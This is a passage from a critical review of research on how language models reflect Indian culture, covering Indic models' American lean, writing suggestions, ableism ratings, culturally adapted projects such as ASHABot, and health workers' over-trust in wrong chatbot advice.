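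The authors present this as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one. Testing it directly would require training the same model once on translated text and once on original Indian text, which none of these studies did. Results from two Indian models also suggest that more local training may not be enough. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, leans toward the United States about as much as Sarvam-M does. Sarvam 30B, whose developers used Indian-language text from the first round of training, still showed less knowledge of Indian culture than Gemma 4. Text in a local language can also be full of Western content. Rathore cites Naous and colleagues, who found that Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-skewed of the Arabic sources they examined.

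### Writing with an Indian model

Agarwal and colleagues also studied how Sarvam-M affects what Indians write. They compared 115 Indians in four groups, using the same four tasks as the 2025 experiment. Twenty-four participants wrote without AI, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 from Sarvam-M, and 26 from Sarvam-M after the researchers had told it that its user was Indian.

The first two groups probably come from the 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which had exactly as many Indians in each. The later paper describes 115 recruits and does not mention reuse, but identical group sizes would be a remarkable coincidence. If the researchers did reuse these people, only 55 writers are new and the study is not an independent replication. Anything odd about the original 24 unassisted writers would affect both papers. Reuse would also mean that the researchers did not randomly assign people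 to GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, so those two groups could differ in ways other than the model they used.

Sarvam-M's suggestions were hardly more Indian than GPT-4o's. For foods and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions were non-Indian, such as pizza, sushi or Oprah Winfrey. But it usually suggested Diwali as the festival, whereas GPT-4o had suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

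The finished essays differed only slightly in their average similarity to essays Indians wrote without AI, which was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.002 to 0.029, but the analysis doesn't seem to account for each person having written four essays. If so, the interval is too narrow, and the two models may well have had the same effect.

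When Sarvam-M was told that its user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic. Food had "spices that tell a story" and festivals were "vibrant and joyful". The average similarity to unassisted Indian writing barely rose, to 0.578. The paper attributes these phrases to a Westernized view of India, but they aren't especially American and fit the other explanation of the 2025 results, a generic machine style, at least as well. Sarvam-M's results can't show which explanation is right, because the model itself leans toward American opinion.

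### Judging ableist remarks

Cultural differences also matter when companies use models to detect abuse online. Phutane and Vashistha (2025) studied this in *Disability Across Cultures*, using ableist remarks, which demean or stereotype disabled people. They had 130 disabled Americans and 45 disabled Indians rate social media comments from 0 to 10, with three to five people rating each comment. Four Western and four Indic models rated the same comments. They conclude that Western models overrate the harm and Indic models underrate it.

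Indians rated the 85 ableist English comments 7.0 for ableism on average, and Americans rated them 6.5. The Western models averaged 8.6 and the Indic models 6.1. Much of the gap between the Indic models and the Indian raters came from Airavata, which averaged 4.0, while Nanda and Gajendra matched the Indian average. The Western models' average was further from the Americans' than from the Indians', so a general tendency to match American opinion can't explain their high ratings.

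The American influence is clearer in individual comments. One person told a disabled person that attending a charity event for their disability had been "very motivating". Indians rated this comment 2.8, Americans 5.8 and the Western models 6.2. Claude and GPT-4 called it "inspiration porn", a term Western activists use for treating disabled people as inspiring simply because they are disabled. Many Indian participants cared more about what the speaker intended and saw the comment as encouraging.

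A model can match the average rating without understanding the harm. Gajendra's output supported the statement that autism isn't a disability, and Airavata's supported the same claim about depression, which Indian participants strongly rejected.

Language also made a large difference to the toxicity ratings. Western models rated the toxicity of "What is wrong with you?" at 8.3 in English but 3.2 in Hindi, although Indians' ratings overall did not differ significantly between the languages. Hindi also has formal and casual words for "you". Indian participants tended to rate remarks using the casual form as less toxic, since they could come from a friend, while several models rated them as more harmful.

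### Whose values should a model match?

In answer to a Pew question about military rule, 30% of the Indians surveyed called it "very good". To get a perfect score for India, a model would have to assign that answer a 30% probability. Few people would want a model that tutors civics students in Delhi to recommend military rule to 30% of them.

Agarwal and colleagues describe three ways for a model to handle such disagreement, taken from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each view in proportion to how many people hold it. Under Overton pluralism, every answer sets out the range of views. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts the view a user asks for. Agarwal and colleagues don't choose between them, and the right choice probably depends on the task. A company that uses a model to predict survey results needs distributional pluralism.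 A tutor should probably follow Overton pluralism, though somebody must still decide which views belong in the range. Someone drafting a speech needs steerable pluralism.

The alignment score rewards only the first kind. It can still help diagnose a model's bias, because a consistent lean toward American answers shows where the model's defaults come from, even if nobody wants it to copy Indian opinion exactly. The paper also sensibly distinguishes global models, for which leaning toward no culture may be best, from regional models, which are supposed to fit one.

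The ableism study shows how hard it is to let a community set the standard. Phutane and Vashistha treat disabled Indians' judgments as the "ground truth". But when many of them saw a comment about losing weight as good health advice, the researchers attributed this partly to cultural bias and warned that ableism could go unrecognized. When Llama and Krutrim rated some comments more leniently after the prompt mentioned India, the researchers called it alarming, although Indian participants had been similarly lenient about other comments. Researchers may have good reasons to overrule a community on some questions, but they are then no longer using its opinion as the standard.

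Treating a country as one culture also hides differences within it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. People's answers to a general questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a specific situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not cover India, but *Fluent but Foreign* relies on the same kind of general survey and treats India as one culture, as its authors acknowledge.

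They also acknowledge that they compared India only with the United States and tested only small Indic models, with at most 24 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They argue that testing small models is still useful because companies are building much larger ones with the same approach and should first find out whether it works. Developers' published results don't yet show whether it does. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam reports a test of users' preferences for its larger 105B model, while other Indian developers report different tests of language or cultural knowledge, which makes their models hard to compare.

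## Systems in use and his advice on design

The Indic models offered developers little cultural adaptation, so teams that make AI tools for Indian or Kenyan users have to do most of it themselves. Vashistha co-authored *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how eight such teams did this. Their projects in health, farming, education and law together cover seven countries and 18 languages. In June and July 2025, the researchers interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts, practitioners who link the developers with field staff and users. They also read papers, web articles and technical documents about each project.

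| Project | Purpose | Countries | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VetBot | Livestock advice | India | under 500 users |
| FarmerChat | Farming advice | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 15,000 farmers |
| PROMPTS | Answers to mothers by text message | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 350,000 women |
| CataractBot | Answers for surgery patients | India | 2,000 patients |
| ASHABot | Answers for community health workers | India | 5,000 workers |
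| ReadAI | Children's reading tests | Colombia, India | 5,000 children |
| Shiksha Copilot | Lesson plans | India | 1,100 teachers |
| LegalTranslateAI | Translation of court documents | Bangladesh, India | 120,000 judgments |

ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI are pseudonyms. Seven of the eight projects run in India, and the Colombian and Bangladeshi ones are adaptations of Indian tools, so the study is mostly about India, with some evidence from Africa.

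### What the teams had to adapt

A team can adapt a model in two ways. In-weight adaptation changes the model's parameters through further training, as the makers of Sarvam-M did. In-context adaptation leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the model's input or the steps around it, for example by rewriting the prompt, adding a glossary or having a person check the output. Most of the projects used an in-context method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches trusted documents for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them.

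The authors name six factors that shaped these choices: language, institution, safety, task, end-user demography and domain.

Language was the most basic problem. VetBot didn't recognize some Tamil dialect words for fever. Its developers added such words to the prompt until there were too many, and then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat's team managed better with a glossary that maps Bhojpuri words to Hindi ones. Existing speech models were made for adults, so ReadAI's parent organization had to train a new one and collected about 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children.

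An institution's rules could determine whether anyone used a system. Teachers submit their lesson plans to supervisors, so they would not consider Shiksha Copilot's plans, however good, unless the plans followed the state's official format, which differs between Telangana and Karnataka.

For safety, PROMPTS sorts its nearly 12,000 daily questions by risk. A small classifier screens each message, the AI handles about 80% of messages, and help desk staff take the critical ones. People had to label about 100,000 messages to train the classifier, because ready-made classifiers failed on messages that mix English with local languages.

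A standard tool can do the opposite of what a task requires. Ordinary speech recognition corrects a speaker's mistakes, but those mistakes are what a reading test measures, so ReadAI's developers made their system rely more on the sound itself.

End-user demography covers users' region, culture, age, gender, literacy and income. For a lesson on vitamins, Shiksha Copilot's model tended to offer Caesar salad as an example, a dish unfamiliar to most children in rural India. The team now asks for Indian examples in the prompt.

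Domain experts know distinctions that a general model misses. When farmers asked VetBot about lambs (*semmari aadu* in Tamil), it returned treatments for goats (*aadu*) until experts noticed the error.

The authors also report that the teams gave no attention to cultural, caste and identity bias, for lack of time and money. Vashistha considers AI safe only if it is unbiased, so nobody can yet call these systems safe by his definition.

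### Human labor and the 12 guidelines

The study's main finding is that human labor and local expertise mattered more to safe, effective systems than technical skill alone. Shiksha Copilot's teachers review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state, and must start again when the curriculum changes. One developer of farming tools put 80% of the fine-tuning effort into collecting and preparing data.

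The interviews show convincingly that the projects needed this work. They can't show that it mattered more than technical skill, since the researchers did not measure outcomes or compare well-staffed teams with technically strong ones. Some of the labor may be temporary. The PROMPTS team trained its own model because waiting for better commercial ones would have left out hundreds of thousands of mothers, but commercial models later overtook its Swahili version. Work that depends on local decisions is harder to eliminate. When Rajasthan introduced a payment for families with a baby girl, ASHABot couldn't answer questions about it until somebody added the policy to its documents.

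The authors draw 12 guidelines from the interviews, which ask four kinds of things of a builder:

- Get the right people and institutions behind the project. Local experts should be equal partners throughout, the system should fit official rules and existing routines, and someone must pay for years of upkeep. AI can't stand in for institutions that don't exist.
- Budget for weak language support. Where a local language has none, adapt a more widely spoken one that users also know. Try in-context methods before training a model.
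- Expect change and failure. Make models easy to replace, start with a small group of users, and test on local material as well as standard benchmarks.
- Plan for users who trust the system too little or too much, and combine simple classifiers, leading models and human reviewers.

The authors did not test the guidelines on a new project, and they acknowledge that the advice applies broadly to software. The guideline about missing institutions may be the most useful, because it helps builders recognize when not to build. VetBot's team struggled when it tried to expand through volunteers without support from government or other institutions.

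No end users took part in the interviews, so every claim about what farmers or patients wanted comes from someone who built or ran the system. The researchers also chose only free, non-profit systems that were already in use, so the sample can't rule out that failed projects had just as many local experts.

Two of the four authors had helped to develop CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot. As safeguards, a colleague with few ties to the participants conducted the interviews without those two, and each project's participants corrected a summary of seven to nine pages. Their corrections should catch factual errors but protect less well against a flattering account, because the participants also had an interest in the projects. The paper does openly describe ASHABot's problems, which is some reassurance.

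### A question's path through ASHABot

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who advise their own villages on matters such as pregnancy, vaccination and contraception. They start with three or four weeks of training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024), which Vashistha co-wrote, describes a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs that uses GPT-4 and was built with Khushi Baby, a non-profit in Rajasthan. From May to August 2024, 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs tried it.

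One ASHA asked in a Hindi voice message about a newborn's slow breathing. The software transcribed *saans* (breath) as *saas* (mother-in-law) and translated the question into English. The system uses both the Hindi and English versions and searches a doctor-curated collection of government guidelines and ASHA handbooks. GPT-4 writes an answer from the retrieved passages and translates it into Hindi. This answer began with a note about a likely translation error and then covered slow breathing.

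If the documents contain no answer, the ASHA gets an "I don't know" message, and the system sends her question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have given relevant replies, GPT-4 picks the most common answer and sends it to her. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the answer to the store.

This second route almost never worked. The bot failed to answer 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives reached a consensus on 19 of those. A consensus answer took more than 58 hours on average, by which time the ASHA had usually found the answer another way. The nurse-midwives received 6,915 requests and accepted 1,491. They told the researchers they had no incentive to do this extra work and that many questions were too basic. Some feared that colleagues would see what they didn't know.

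The ASHAs were much happier. They liked getting detailed answers at any hour and being able to ask simple or embarrassing questions without being scolded. One had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowd, asked the bot what to do, and was relieved by its advice that the missed doses could wait a month. The authors present this as a benefit, and it was for her, but when workers take their mistakes to the bot, supervisors who ought to know about them may not find out.

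Some ASHAs avoided subjects such as domestic violence because they thought someone might be reading. The paper calls this belief mistaken, but it also reports that the research team and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the questions throughout. The women were therefore right that someone could see their conversations, although their supervisors could not.

The usage figures make engagement look stronger than it was. ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, and 59% of them were taps on follow-up questions the bot suggested. One woman sent 555 of the messages. A field worker regularly phoned participants to encourage them, and the researchers interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least ten questions.

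Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) later interviewed 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen had heard of the bot, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with other digital tools. One blamed her workload and another the cost of mobile data. The sample is small and comes from one district, but two of ASHABot's builders are co-authors and had no reason to make it look unused. The 5,000 workers in the eight-project study may include many who rarely open it.

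### When the answer is wrong

Before the trial, two doctors on the research team checked samples of ASHABot's answers and scored their accuracy at 94% and 85%. Some wrong answers will therefore reach ASHAs, so it matters whether they notice them. ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they gradually stopped double-checking the bot's answers, and that if the bot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, they were more inclined to believe the bot. The one ASHA who reported disagreeing with the bot did so twice and stuck to her own view, but the bot was right both times.

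Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) tested this more directly in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. They showed 61 ASHAs pictures of chatbot conversations, half of which gave wrong advice, and asked whether they would follow the advice. In ambiguous cases, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth, the ASHAs accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers. But the researchers did not record what each woman would have done without the chatbot, so some may already have agreed with the advice.

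The ASHAs received the same advice in four versions: a neutral one, one that cited what most local ASHAs do, one that told a fellow ASHA's story, and one written on behalf of the health department. They liked the story best, choosing it in 84% to 90% of its head-to-head comparisons, but it also made them more likely to accept wrong advice. They liked the health department version least, but it made them better at telling right advice from wrong. The ranking is tentative because the ambiguous cases included only about 60 wrong answers, or around 15 per version.

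This result complicates Vashistha's larger argument, because the design that felt most familiar to users was also the riskiest. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore warn against maximizing cultural alignment for its own sake. ASHABot's display name includes *Saheli*, Hindi for a female friend, but the bot doesn't tell stories about colleagues. One ASHA trusted the real bot because of its link to the state government, which also complicates the finding about official voices.

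Sehgal and colleagues warn that ASHAs may defer to incorrect AI output too, but they rely on earlier research, including Wadhwa and colleagues' study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides more independent evidence, from physicians who answered medical questions first alone and then with a model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. That figure was 92% when the physician saw no support for the model's answer in the sources it cited, and 35% when at least one source seemed to support it.

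If trained physicians defer this often, ASHAs with a few weeks of training probably do as well. The result also casts doubt on making an AI's sources more visible, a remedy that Ramjee and colleagues suggest exploring. The citations did not necessarily persuade the physicians, who may have been readier to see support for answers they already found plausible. Still, anyone adding citations to ASHABot should first check that they don't make wrong answers more convincing.

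Wadhwa and colleagues propose judging health chatbots by calibrated trust, which is the share of right answers that users follow minus the share of wrong answers they follow. Someone who follows 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones scores 30 points, and someone who follows everything scores zero. This is a better target than popularity, since choosing by popularity would have favored the storyteller. Measuring calibrated trust takes little more than a survey, but researchers have to show people wrong medical advice and correct it afterward, as this team did.

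They also suggest that a chatbot switch voices to suit the situation and take into account what a family can actually do. Neither idea has been tested in a working system. To switch voices, the bot would have to recognize an ambiguous case, which is often the hard part.

### Friction, evaluation and data

After the writing experiment with Indians and Americans, Vashistha and his co-authors proposed deliberate friction, meaning that a writing tool should collect information from its users before it starts making suggestions. This could be a personal profile or samples of their writing, which the tool would use to imitate their style.

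The Sarvam-M experiment comes closest to testing the profile. Telling the model that its user was Indian changed the items it named but not its generic style. A fuller profile might do better. Writing samples look more promising, because they show the model a style instead of a nationality, but none of Vashistha's studies has tested personal samples. The culturally matched drafts in Sakai and colleagues' email study changed people's writing very little, but they followed a style that the researchers had chosen for a whole country. Users would have to give up time and privacy, and those who skipped the request would still get the Western default.

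Agarwal and colleagues recommend evaluating models with both "thick" methods, such as workshops where local people judge a model's output, and "wide" ones, such as comparisons with national surveys. The surveys show how a whole population answers, while the workshops can reveal differences within it and why an output feels wrong.

They carried out the broad, survey-based half of the proposal in their test of Indic models, which was cheap because the World Values Survey and Pew had already collected the data. They held no workshops, so the combination of surveys and workshops is untested. Workshops would need organizers and participants in each region, and developers would have to repeat them as models change. The proposal also lacks a rule for handling conflicting results from workshops and surveys.

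FarmerChat's team already does something similar on a small scale. It worked with local experts to transcribe farmers' voice messages correctly, and it tests each new speech model against those transcripts. The test penalizes mistakes in farming terms, since confusing "mushroom" with *masoor* (red lentils) can spoil a whole question. The team found large differences between models and chose the best one for each language. This supports testing on local material, although it measures how accurately a model transcribes farmers' speech, not whether it reflects their values.

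Last, Agarwal and colleagues propose that local non-profits, universities and civic groups look after small, regularly updated collections of prompts, examples and social norms. Communities would decide what goes into the collections and who, if anyone, may use them. Communities could also use the material to check models for misrepresentation.

*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points to similar projects by Masakhane, a community that develops AI by and for Africans, and Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition by and for Māori people. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing data, recently added a way for communities to get paid for their data. These examples show that communities can run such projects, but not that the resulting data makes a general model fit a culture better.

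If Agarwal and colleagues are right that the Indic models' main problem is Western training text, a small collection with restricted access can't outweigh that text. It is better suited to finding the models' faults, which takes far fewer examples, but the companies that own the models would still have to fix those faults.

The work would fall mainly on the communities. Even for ReadAI's narrow task, 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labeling 33,000 samples, on top of the work of trained annotators. A collection of social norms would also need people to settle disputes, such as whether to include a custom that some members consider harmful. Agarwal and colleagues say the work should not become free labor for AI companies, but they don't say who would pay for it.
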